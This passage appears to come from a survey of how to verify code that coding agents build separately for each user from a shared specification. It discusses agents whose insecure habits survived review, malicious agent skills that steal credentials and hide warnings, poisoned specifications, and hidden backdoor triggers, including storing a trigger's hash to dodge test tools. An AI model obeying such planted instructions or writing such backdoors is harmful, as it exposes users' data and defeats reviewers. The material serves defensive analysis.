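| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
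| Tasks designed to remove this weakness | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Practising on clean tasks did not remove the contamination in any of the three systems. Clean tasks do not penalise the insecure code, because it works normally when the server is genuine, so the agent has no reason to drop the habit. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the weakness made much difference. With those tasks, Hyperagents deleted the contamination, but DGM kept its insecure tool alongside a new safe one, and SICA kept the bad instruction in a weaker, conditional form.

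Unlike in Thompson's attack, the contamination here is in text that people can read, either a tool's code or a sentence in the agent's instructions. Someone who read that text would probably find the contamination, whereas reading the source doesn't reveal Thompson's attack. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security scanners to find these examples easily, although a more careful attacker might choose something less obvious.

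Automatic reviewers did not reliably block insecure changes. In SICA, a committee of three language models reviews each proposed change, and it let the insecure instructions through. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent flagged the behaviour as a bad security practice and proposed a correction, but the committee's only feedback was to simplify the wording, and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno also added a reviewer instructed to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the ordinary solutions were then insecure. In the next round it objected, and all the solutions were safe.

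That suggests a veto that applies regardless of test scores. Roesner and Kohno also propose explicit security guidance in the agent's instructions, a trusted set of security tasks alongside any outside benchmark, and human supervision of the changes. Putting a word like "secure" in a task's name did not reliably protect the code, since a contaminated Hyperagents agent still skipped the server check in a function called `secure_fetch`.

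Nobody is known to use these three systems to write production software, and Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would fail. Better models may resist more often. The mechanism still matters for per-user builds. A whenwords library would be unaffected because it makes no web connections, but a NanoClaw copy connects to many services. An agent with the same weakness could write a Spotify connection that passes every test but does not check which server it is connecting to.

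### Asking several models

If nobody can inspect a model's weights, perhaps other models can recognise its bad output. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes sending the same request to n models from different makers. Each model Mᵢ writes a candidate program cᵢ. Every other model Mⱼ then calculates how likely it would have been to write that program:

L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) = (1/|cᵢ|) × Σₖ log P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, Mⱼ)

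Here wₖ is the k-th token of the program and |cᵢ| is its length in tokens. L is therefore the average log probability per token, and is higher for code that Mⱼ finds natural. The score of a candidate is the average over all the other models, with the sign reversed:

score(cᵢ) = −(1/(n − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ)

The user takes the program with the lowest score. If one model has a backdoor and adds strange code, the other models should assign that code a low probability, which raises the program's score. The user doesn't need to know which model has the backdoor, only that most of the others don't share it.

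McDanel proposes this idea without testing it in an experiment, and names two assumptions. One is that the harmful part must be fairly large compared with the whole program, because the score is an average. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average log probability of −0.3 and a harmful line consists of 20 tokens that average −5. In a function of 60 tokens, the line raises the score from 0.3 to about 1.87, which is easy to notice. In a program of 2,000 tokens, it raises the score only to about 0.35, and a harmless difference in programming style could easily have a bigger effect. Scoring each line separately would reduce the problem, but would also flag many lines that are merely unusual.

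McDanel's score measures how typical code is, but harmful or insecure code can be typical too. For example, the lines that turn off a server check are common in public code, where programmers use them for testing. Other models might therefore score them as typical in a program that connects to the web.

The other assumption is that the models have different origins, so they do not all have the same hidden weakness. The comparison with a second compiler is weakest here. Wheeler answered the objection that two compilers might share a fault by arguing that a self-copying backdoor is too elaborate to appear in both by accident. That argument also works for models if the danger is sabotage inside one company, but not if the harmful pattern comes from public text, because developers of different models train on much of the same public code. An attacker who plants enough bad examples in that code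 could influence several models without access to any of the companies. Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way, and measurements show that separate models do share some of them.

Using several models is worth the extra cost for some programs because it makes sabotage at a single provider harder to hide. But agreement among models is much weaker evidence than a match in double-compiling, where identical files show that the compiler corresponds to its source, given the method's assumptions.

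### When nobody checks the output

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to carry out steps such as reviews and tests. If they use a tool to skip, shorten or automate one of these steps, and nobody verifies the tool's output, they must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it reliably meets its requirements. The demands are strictest when a tool could put an error into the aircraft's software, as a code generator can, and a failure of that software would be catastrophic.

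The rule lets developers provide evidence about either the tool or each result. They can usually leave a compiler unqualified because they test the compiled program anyway. With a fixed generator like GeneXus, they could qualify the tool once instead of checking each customer's code separately.

Verifying the builder itself is hardly possible when the builder is a coding agent. Its makers would need to specify precisely what code it should write for any request, and then find evidence that the model always writes such code. They would also have to reconsider that evidence whenever the model changes, which may happen several times a year. Proofs about the finished program can make it unnecessary to trust the builder, but most programs built for one user have no such proofs.

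The remaining option is to verify each copy of the output separately, and that verification must not depend on the same unqualified tool. With whenwords, the agent writes both the library and the test file, so its report that all tests passed is not independent evidence. Running the 125 published cases with a test program that the agent did not write would remove that dependence.

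## Auditing the specification instead of the code

When reviewers cannot read every user's generated source, they can still read the specification that all users share. Monperrus recommends auditing the specification instead of each line of generated code, because an error in it reaches every program that agents build from it. A project would keep its specification under full review and regenerate the code when needed, as it already does with compiled files. Monperrus cites a team of three to seven engineers who built a million lines of code with Codex in five months, without writing any by hand. They treat their documentation folder, not the code, as the reference.

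Di Santi would make the specification the only authority. An agent would write each new version from the specification alone, not from the previous program, and developers would not need to read the resulting code.

For whenwords, reviewers would audit about 500 lines of text and 125 tests once, for users of every programming language. As with shared source code, the audit would then take little work per user. But concluding that each user's copy is safe also requires assuming that reviewers can understand the specification, that it determines everything that matters, and that agents follow it.

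### How much text a reviewer can check

Monperrus suggests limiting a specification to 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The specification in Monperrus's experiment is well under the limit at 926 words. Attractor's is 34,900 words, 23 times the limit, and would take almost six hours to read at the same pace. That is still much less work than reading 18 separate implementations. Monperrus warns that a long specification may also contradict itself in ways that appear only when several parts of the program interact.

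Even a short specification can contradict itself. Breunig reports in *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* that Mathias Lafeldt, a contributor to whenwords, found a conflict about rounding within a month of the release. SPEC.md required agents to round up in several situations, but three of the tests required rounding down.

Suppose the text requires "3 hours ago" for an event two and a half hours ago, but a test requires "2 hours ago". The installation prompt says that all tests must pass, so an agent cannot follow both the text and the prompt. One agent might round all halves down, while another might follow the text and add an exception for each of the three tested inputs. Both implementations would pass all 125 tests, but they would give different answers for three and a half hours if no test covers that case.

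Lafeldt's discovery is good evidence for reviewing specifications. A reader found the fault without looking at any generated code, and correcting the specification helps everyone who later builds the library, in any language.

### Precision where people need it

Anthis's objection that precise English would be longer than code applies directly to this proposal. In LeadDev's report, Anthis adds that someone who takes the time to write such a specification might as well write code, which guarantees the precision. Mitsui (2026) similarly argues in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that a requirement settling every question would be the program.

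The reply is that people need precision only where they care about the result. A whenwords user cares about when "just now" changes to "1 minute ago", but probably not about what the agent calls its variables. Monperrus gives a similar rule, that sentences about inputs, outputs and conditions belong in a specification, while a sentence that names a data structure, a library or a language feature is probably too detailed. Willison makes a similar distinction between whole parts of a system, preferring agent-written plugins around a tested, shared core.

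In that arrangement the precise part is ordinary shared code, so the reply answers Anthis only for the parts where mistakes do little harm. It also assumes people know in advance which details they care about. Monperrus says to treat any behaviour the specification does not describe as intentionally undefined, but specification writers leave many gaps by oversight.

Monperrus suggests finding these gaps by going through every tool call, outside connection and error condition in the generated code and asking whether the specification describes it. This would catch a `timeago` that sends timestamps to a stranger's server. But it requires someone to read the generated code, which the proposal was meant to avoid, and a different copy may do other things that the specification doesn't describe. SPEC.md could forbid network connections, which would make the leak a clear violation, but someone would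 still have to check each copy for it.

### Security choices that Symphony leaves open

Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) includes part of Symphony's specification, which does not require any single policy on when an agent needs approval, what its sandbox lets it reach, or when a human operator must confirm an action. The specification's non-goals include a mandatory default for these policies and strong sandbox controls beyond those the agent and operating system already provide.

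Kotliarskyi and colleagues also print a later passage, under which each implementation should document its policy and must not let an approval request stall a run indefinitely. The implementation may pass the request to an operator, resolve it automatically or fail the run. Both copies below would therefore conform.

| Situation | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to run a command | Approves automatically | Asks an operator, and fails the run after an hour without an answer |
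| The agent wants to change a file | Approves automatically | Asks an operator, with the same time limit |
| The agent needs an answer from the user | Fails the run | Passes the question to an operator |
| Sandbox | None beyond the operating system's normal limits | One project folder and a short list of network services |

The first three entries for Copy A come from the specification's example of a high-trust setup. Copy B is hypothetical. If someone adds a task to the project board that tells the agent to upload the company's passwords, Copy A may carry it out, while Copy B lets an operator refuse.

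OpenAI has a reason to leave this open, since some teams run Symphony in trusted environments and others need stricter controls. But an auditor who reads only the specification can only warn users about the choice. Someone has to inspect a particular copy to find out which policy it follows. Its documentation may help, but the same agent probably wrote both the documentation and the code.

### How agents fill accidental gaps

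An agent usually fills an accidental gap in a specification without mentioning it. Suppose a requirement says to remove duplicate occurrences from the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]. An agent could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 5].

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a set of 1,304 small programming tasks with four ambiguous rewordings of each. Six models wrote five programs for every wording. The researchers compared the programs in pairs and counted a conflict if the two had different outcomes on at least one test.

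On tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, 14.09% of pairs of programs written by GPT-4 conflicted when the wording was clear, and 28.29% when it was ambiguous. On another benchmark, BigCodeBench, the conflict rate across different models rose from 51.04% with clear wording to 57.28% with ambiguous wording. Most of the disagreement between models therefore occurred even when the wording was clear. Ordinary mistakes probably account for much of it, since one of the models solved only about 6% of the clearly worded tasks.

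Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, seem to find the opposite. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs per benchmark task from deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the 378 simple Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

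The programs often agreed on a wrong interpretation of the task. In 23% to 55% of the flawed MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the benchmark's tests. For example, one original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

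The two results are compatible because they count different things. Orchid's conflict rate is an average over pairs of programs, whereas Richter and Papadakis count the tasks on which every program agrees. Suppose an agent writes ten programs for each of 100 ambiguous tasks:

- For 50 tasks, all ten programs agree, so none of the 45 possible pairs conflict.
- For the other 50 tasks, five programs follow one reading and five follow another, so 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 pairs conflict (55.6%).

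The agent then gives a single reading for half of the tasks, and the average conflict rate is 27.8%. Both figures are close to the published ones.

The studies also found that vague wording increases disagreement on average. Disagreement doubled for GPT-4 in Orchid and rose 2.79-fold in Richter and Papadakis's tests. The exact rates may differ for current agents, because Orchid's models date from 2023 to January 2025 and Richter and Papadakis's newest is from late 2025.

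An agent building software separately for two users will often interpret a vague sentence in the specification the same way for both, though not necessarily as its author intended. Users of different agents are more likely to get software that behaves differently.

### What agreement between copies can show

Monperrus recommends giving a specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. If the programs behave differently and neither contains a mistake, the specification has a gap, but it may have one even if they behave alike.

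Repeating the test many times helps less than one might expect. Suppose k independent runs of one agent all give the same behaviour. Richter and Papadakis use a standard formula for how many runs it takes to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share ε of future runs would behave differently:

k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up

Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs would behave differently takes about 300 matching runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Sonnet 4.5. Ten matching runs only show that at most about 26% would differ, so a maintainer could not rule out that a quarter of users will get different behaviour. Even 300 matching runs would not show that the agent interpreted the specification as intended.

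Some tools write several programs and ask the user a question only if the programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model playing the user. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% for the original descriptions. Depending on the set of flawed tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything in 11% to 49.7% of cases.

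### Tests that miss the open question

Mitsui measured whether tests reveal these choices. The experiment used 40 small tasks, each with one decision deliberately left open and two reference programs intended to differ only in that decision. A test suite can reveal the decision only if at least one of its tests passes on one reference program and fails on the other.

Three models wrote five suites per task, 600 in all, and 42.7% contained no such test. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models. So when an agent writes both a program and its tests, a clean test report often doesn't show how the agent filled a gap. The whenwords prompt partly avoids this problem by having every agent use the same published tests, but those tests cover only the questions their author thought of.

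Mitsui's results on reviewing are more encouraging for Monperrus's proposal. Mitsui gave a model the requirement, the tests and the finished program, and asked where the program might depart from the intended behaviour. The model named the open decision in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the requirement for gaps instead, it named the decision in all 30. The difference is large, though the test was small, with ten tasks and three reviews of each.

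The reviews of the requirement listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted decision. In Orchid, too, models flagged clear requirements about as often as ambiguous ones. So an AI reviewer can suggest gaps, but someone has to decide which ones are worth closing.

### Decision pins

Mitsui proposes closing a gap with a "decision pin", a record with three parts:

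pin = (d, x, v)

Here d is the open question in words, x is an input on which the possible answers give different results, and v is the result that a person chose. A model and a person make the pin together:

1. The model lists the questions that the requirement leaves open.
2. For each question, the model writes two throwaway programs that answer it differently, and suggests an input.
3. The computer runs both programs on that input, and keeps the input only if the results differ.
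4. The person sees the two results and picks one.

Mitsui's worked example is a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The requirement does not say what to do with a negative radius. One throwaway program reports an error and the other uses the number as given. For `volume_sphere(-2)`, the first gives an error and the second gives −33.51, so this input separates them. The person chooses the error, and the pin is:

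- d: how to treat a negative radius
- x: `volume_sphere(-2)`
- v: an error

An ordinary example such as `volume_sphere(3.5)` would not settle the question, because both programs return 179.59. In whenwords, an example to settle the rounding conflict could use an event 150 minutes ago, with "3 hours ago" as the chosen result, but an event exactly three hours ago would not work.

Mitsui tested pins with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model found an input that separated the two reference programs for 37 of the 40 tasks. After Mitsui excluded inputs that separated the programs for an unrelated reason or that the later checks could not use, 34 pins remained for Sonnet and 36 for GPT.

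A pin can serve as a test. On 703 separately generated programs, the pins and the benchmark's own test input gave the same classification of the agent's choice 96% to 97% of the time. Mitsui read the 24 programs on which they disagreed and found that each method was sometimes wrong. For example, four programs crashed by accident on the pinned input, and the check wrongly counted the crash as a deliberate error.

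A pin can also serve as an instruction to the next agent. All 210 programs written with a pin in the prompt gave the required result on the pinned input, though this is weak evidence because the prompt contained the answer. On other inputs, pins did no better than a prose rule with a precisely stated scope. Their practical advantage is that one record serves as both instruction and test, so nobody has to keep two separate records in agreement.

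Pins would suit a project like whenwords, whose maintainer could publish them for all agents to use. The evidence comes from very small functions with one planted decision each, and Mitsui did not measure how much work it takes to make the choices. Only 37% to 40% of the points for which the models found a separating input concerned the planted decision, so a person may face more minor choices than important ones.

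### Learning from the implementation

In March 2026, two months after releasing whenwords, Breunig said in a talk that writing code raises questions nobody thought of beforehand, and that the answers should go back into the specification. He said the project had rested on the mistaken idea that specifications and tests simply produce code. Vercel and Pydantic had large existing test collections when they used agents to rebuild the Bash command line and the Python language, yet contributors to such projects still had 20-comment discussions about the right way to implement something. Breunig now calls libraries without code "toys", because no working implementation has proved them.

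To capture these answers, Breunig built a prototype called Plumb. It runs whenever a developer commits code, which means saving a set of changes to the project's history:

1. Plumb compares the code with the previous commit and reads the conversations with the coding agent since then.
2. A language model picks out the decisions and removes duplicates.
3. Plumb blocks the commit until the developer has approved, edited or rejected each decision.
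4. Plumb adds the approved decisions to the specification, and reports which requirements still lack tests or code.

Plumb also logs each decision and whether the user or the model made it. In one entry from Plumb's own development, the user chose to update the specification once for a whole group of decisions instead of separately for each. An owner can later use the log to find out why a piece of code exists.

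Breunig lists several limits. Plumb works only with one Python testing tool, so it cannot yet use language-independent tests like those of whenwords. It sometimes lists the same decision twice, and rejecting a decision does not undo the code. Breunig has not tried it on large projects. Plumb can also record only the decisions its language model detects. If an agent writes `volume_sphere` without checking for negative numbers, the function can return −33.51 because of a missing check, which may not appear in either the conversation or the changed lines. A decision pin can flag this choice before an agent writes the program.

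If the decisions users approve in a tool like Plumb stay in each user's copy of the specification, the specifications drift apart as the code did, and an audit of the public one covers less and less of what users have. Users could send their decisions back to the project, as Lafeldt did with the rounding conflict, but the maintainer would then have to separate corrections that everyone needs from personal preferences.

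### Specifications that agents misapply

Even a specification without gaps is useful only if agents follow it. Di Santi admits that an agent can violate the specification unnoticed because nobody reads the output. He relies on tests outside the agent to catch violations.

Mitsui gives an example in which agents broke one rule by applying another. The prompt contained twelve rules in prose. One said that a function must preserve the numeric type of its input, so `octagonal_number(3.5)` should return 29.75. Another said that invalid input, including values of the wrong type, must cause an error. Given only the rule about preserving type, both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 wrote a function that returned 29.75. Given all twelve, both treated a decimal number as the wrong type and wrote a function that rejected it. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer, but removing any other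 rule did not.

Both rules are sensible, and they conflict only if the agent interprets "wrong type" in a particular way. Mitsui asked both models to name any existing rules that conflicted with the type-preservation rule, and neither named the right one in five attempts. Running the function on 3.5 showed the problem immediately. Reviewers who read only the text of a specification could easily miss such a conflict too.

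The problem may be rare. In Mitsui's set, only this pair of rules caused it, and it affected two tasks. Rules that Mitsui wrote to oppose the existing ones rarely changed the recorded behaviour. But the tasks were small and shared no code, and a specification like Attractor's has far more rules that could interact.

### Specifications and skills as commands

An agent that faithfully follows malicious instructions is dangerous. The agent that reads SPEC.md can usually run commands and open files with the user's permissions. An attacker who altered the file could add a requirement that every copy send its timestamps somewhere, and agents would write that into the Ruby, Rust and Python versions.

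The attack could also happen entirely during the build. A line could tell the agent to download and run a "setup script" that steals the user's passwords before the agent has written a single function. The finished library might be flawless, so its source code and tests wouldn't reveal the theft, though a log of the session might.

The best-documented cases involve skills like those that add features to NanoClaw. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes four places where a publisher can hide an attack: the description that makes a skill look harmless, the main instruction file (SKILL.md), the accompanying scripts, and other files the instructions refer to. *MalSkillBench* (2026) adds that a false description can influence which skill an agent selects.

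Researchers found several hundred malicious skills during 2026:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills with 632 vulnerabilities between them. Of those vulnerabilities, 532 (84.2%) were in the plain-language SKILL.md files. The most common types were running scripts from another computer, manipulating the agent's behaviour and collecting passwords or keys. Some instructions told the agent to suppress security warnings.
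- *MalSkills* (2026) scanned a collection of about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. Two researchers examined these by hand and confirmed that 400 were malicious. Nearly 90% of the confirmed skills stole data.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 case from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. A deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked both developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps.

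The 400 skills are only about 0.3% of the collection, but users do not choose skills at random, and attackers can give theirs attractive names. Keeping instructions short is no protection, since *Do Not Mention This to the User* found no correlation between the length of a SKILL.md file and its number of vulnerabilities.

### What signing and review can prevent

A maintainer can sign a specification, and users can check the signature before their agent opens the file. They can also record the hash of a version that reviewers have examined and refuse any other. Either check would stop an attacker who alters the file on a download site. A hash matters for whenwords because Breunig's installation prompt does not name a version. The signature or hash has to cover every file the agent will read, including scripts. Neither can protect against a web page the agent looks up during the build.

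Signing does not help if the publisher is the attacker. The publisher of DeepSeek-Claw could have signed the skill with a valid signature, and only users who knew which signature to expect could have noticed a problem.

Review can catch a malicious publisher, but existing checks miss many cases. Of the 400 skills that *MalSkills* confirmed as malicious, 262 came from three registries that say they screen skills for security. One of them, ClawHub, uses its own moderation system and the malware scanner VirusTotal. The paper's tool did better than those checks, but 220 of its 620 warnings were false alarms, so people still had to read the results. General AI reviewers are a poor substitute because they do badly on instruction files for agents.

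A specification as short as SPEC.md is practical for a person to read carefully, and one such reading can protect every later user who checks that they have the same file. A reader would probably notice an instruction to upload passwords, but could more easily miss an insecure instruction with a plausible excuse, such as accepting any server certificate so that tests run offline.

Users can also limit what a malicious specification can do. To build whenwords, an agent needs the specification, the tests, a compiler or interpreter, and one folder to write in. It does not need the user's passwords or unrestricted internet access, and running it in a container without either would prevent most theft during the build. But the container would not stop the agent from writing a harmful function that the specification requires, and that function would later run inside the user's application with all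 of the application's access.

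## Testing copies and comparing them with one another

An agent can make mistakes in the code it writes even when the specification has been reviewed, and running a copy is the easiest way to look for them. A tester does not have to read the source, and a small library can process a million inputs in minutes. If many users have copies of the same program, they can also give every copy the same inputs and see where the answers differ.

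### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a copy gives a wrong answer for a share p of the inputs its user will supply. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p satisfies

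(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean run of 1,000 tests therefore shows that the copy fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs, and a clean run of a million shows that it fails on less than about 3 in a million.

The bound holds only under these conditions:

- The tests are a random sample of the inputs the user will really supply.
- The tester knows the right answers.
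- Nobody has adjusted the code to pass these particular tests.

The 125 published whenwords tests give no such bound, because Breunig chose them by hand and the agent edits its code until they pass. They may still expose more faults than random tests would. For example, a `timeago` function might switch to "1 minute ago" at 50 seconds instead of 45. If a tester picks times uniformly at random from the past ten years, only 5 of about 315 million seconds reveal the mistake, so a million random tests have a 1.6% chance of exposing it. A hand-picked test at 45 seconds always exposes it. In a chat application, where many messages are less than a minute old, users could see the wrong phrase every day.

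Testing also cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft software needs. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at this level, even if several separately written versions run side by side.

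### A trigger that random tests miss

Suppose a poisoned web page leads an agent to write a `timeago` function that runs a hidden command when the timestamp is exactly 7,316,204,991,358,027,643 and otherwise works normally. A 64-bit timestamp has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including the trigger. Trying every timestamp at a billion per second would take about 584 years.

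The 3/n bound still holds for this copy, which fails on fewer than 3 in a million random inputs. But the attacker knows the trigger and does not choose inputs at random. In a NanoClaw copy, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in an incoming message. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence that accidental failures will be rare, but almost no evidence about what happens when someone chooses the input deliberately.

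Testers can improve their chances by recording which lines of the program run. If no test executes the hidden command, the record shows an unused line that someone can read. Some testing tools also look for comparisons in the code and try the values they find there. An attacker can get around those tools by storing only a hash of the trigger. Testers should also check what the program does besides returning a phrase. If they run the tests in a container that logs every attempt to reach the network, they would catch a `timeago` that sends each timestamp to a stranger, provided it does so during the tests.

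### Twenty programs from two specifications

Di Santi argues for discarding source code, partly on the basis of an experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna. The model wrote ten programs from each of two fixed specifications, without seeing any earlier version. One specification describes an engine that prices orders, with volume discounts and sales tax. The other describes an engine that decides whether a user may do something, and refuses if any rule forbids it.

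| | Pricing | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 10 | 10 |
| Chosen normal and boundary cases per program | 9 | 12 |
| Unknown or invalid inputs per program | 4 | 8 |
| Random cases per program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures in all programs | 0 | 0 |

For a single program, 1,000 random tests without a failure show a failure rate below about 0.3%. A shop with 10,000 orders a month could still get up to 30 wrong prices a month, if its orders resembled the test orders. Pooling the ten runs into 10,000 tests doesn't give a tighter bound for each copy. Runs that use the same inputs can all miss the same fault, and even with different inputs the bound would apply only to the average copy.

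The chosen cases test the exact subtotals at which the discount changes, which random orders would rarely include. The discount rises when the subtotal reaches 100,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 cents. A program that required the subtotal to exceed those amounts would be wrong for only those three values. If subtotals were spread evenly up to 2 million cents, 1,000 random orders would have about a 0.15% chance of including one of them.

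By the same formula, even after ten successes out of ten, up to about 26% of future programs could fail the tests. Di Santi acknowledges that ten runs are few, and that the programs are single functions that store no data. Their specifications were also unusually exact, stating the rounding rule and the steps at which to apply it. The result is good evidence that an agent can repeatedly build a small program from a precise text. It doesn't show whether different agents make different mistakes, because all 20 programs came from one model.

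### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the most common answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in a journal in 1986, describes a 1984 test of that assumption. Working without discussing the task with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests would not filter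 out the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

To test independence, they calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, then

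P₀ = Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that none fails,

P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ) is the chance that exactly one fails,

and the expected number of shared failures in a million tests is 10⁶ × (1 − P₀ − P₁). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at 127 for the students' programs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected value. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

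About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One task, for example, was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle at one point was zero, but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and did not think any of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working alone made mistakes in the same places.

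### The same program from coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in June with the same specification. The study combined five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with various models to make 23 agents, and each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. Unlike the students, the agents had no chance to correct a program that failed the entry tests.

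| | Students, 1984 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average than those written by Knight and Leveson's students, but this is little evidence of how they compare with professional programmers' work. Shape of Code notes that programs in later human studies also had much lower error rates than the students' programs.

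The worst agent program failed on about 1% of inputs but still got through the entry tests. Its chance of doing so was

(1 − 0.010469)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. If 1,000 users each received a copy that bad, about 120 of the copies would pass. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million would pass 92% of the time.

Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains them, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake gives the wrong answer.

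Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Of 158 such pairs from different harnesses, 87 did. However, none of the admitted Codex programs failed, so the choice of agent did matter.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. That explanation fits a different fault, where the specification didn't define how to measure an angle and two reasonable methods gave different results in very close cases. The circle mistake looks more like a wrong method for a clear requirement. Whatever the cause, a project that publishes a specification could add one test with three nearly aligned points, and every agent that later runs it would have to compute the circle correctly to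 pass.

### Voting among three copies

A user could run three copies and take the majority answer. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. 56% of single programs had no failures, compared with 68% of groups.

A simple calculation shows where the remaining failures probably come from. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, a group would fail there whenever it contained at least two of them, which is the case for 5,406 groups. The mean would then be

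5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131

which is almost exactly the published value. If three such programs failed independently, voting would leave less than one failure in a million. When they share the fault, voting leaves all 419.

Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the mean would be about 173 for single programs and about 136 for groups. Voting is still useful to someone who cannot tell whether their copy is the bad one. But the experiment covers one task, and each agent wrote only one program per language, so these figures may not hold for other software.

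Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July, studied a wider range of tasks. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then measured the effectiveness of voting as

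effectiveness = actual gain in reliability / gain expected if failures were independent

| How the group of programs varied | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain, and only about a quarter when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. A user who has one clearly better model may gain more from using it alone than from adding the votes of weaker ones.

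On ordinary tests, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, and the share rose to 71.8% on boundary cases, which test unusual inputs. Programs that failed differently could still have made the same mistake. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had ignored how the values were arranged.

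Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and several of those they tested were old by 2026. Stronger models in the study shared fewer failures with other models, so current agents may do better than the overall figures suggest. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, which matters for a project whose users mostly run the same agent.

### What users can learn by comparing their copies

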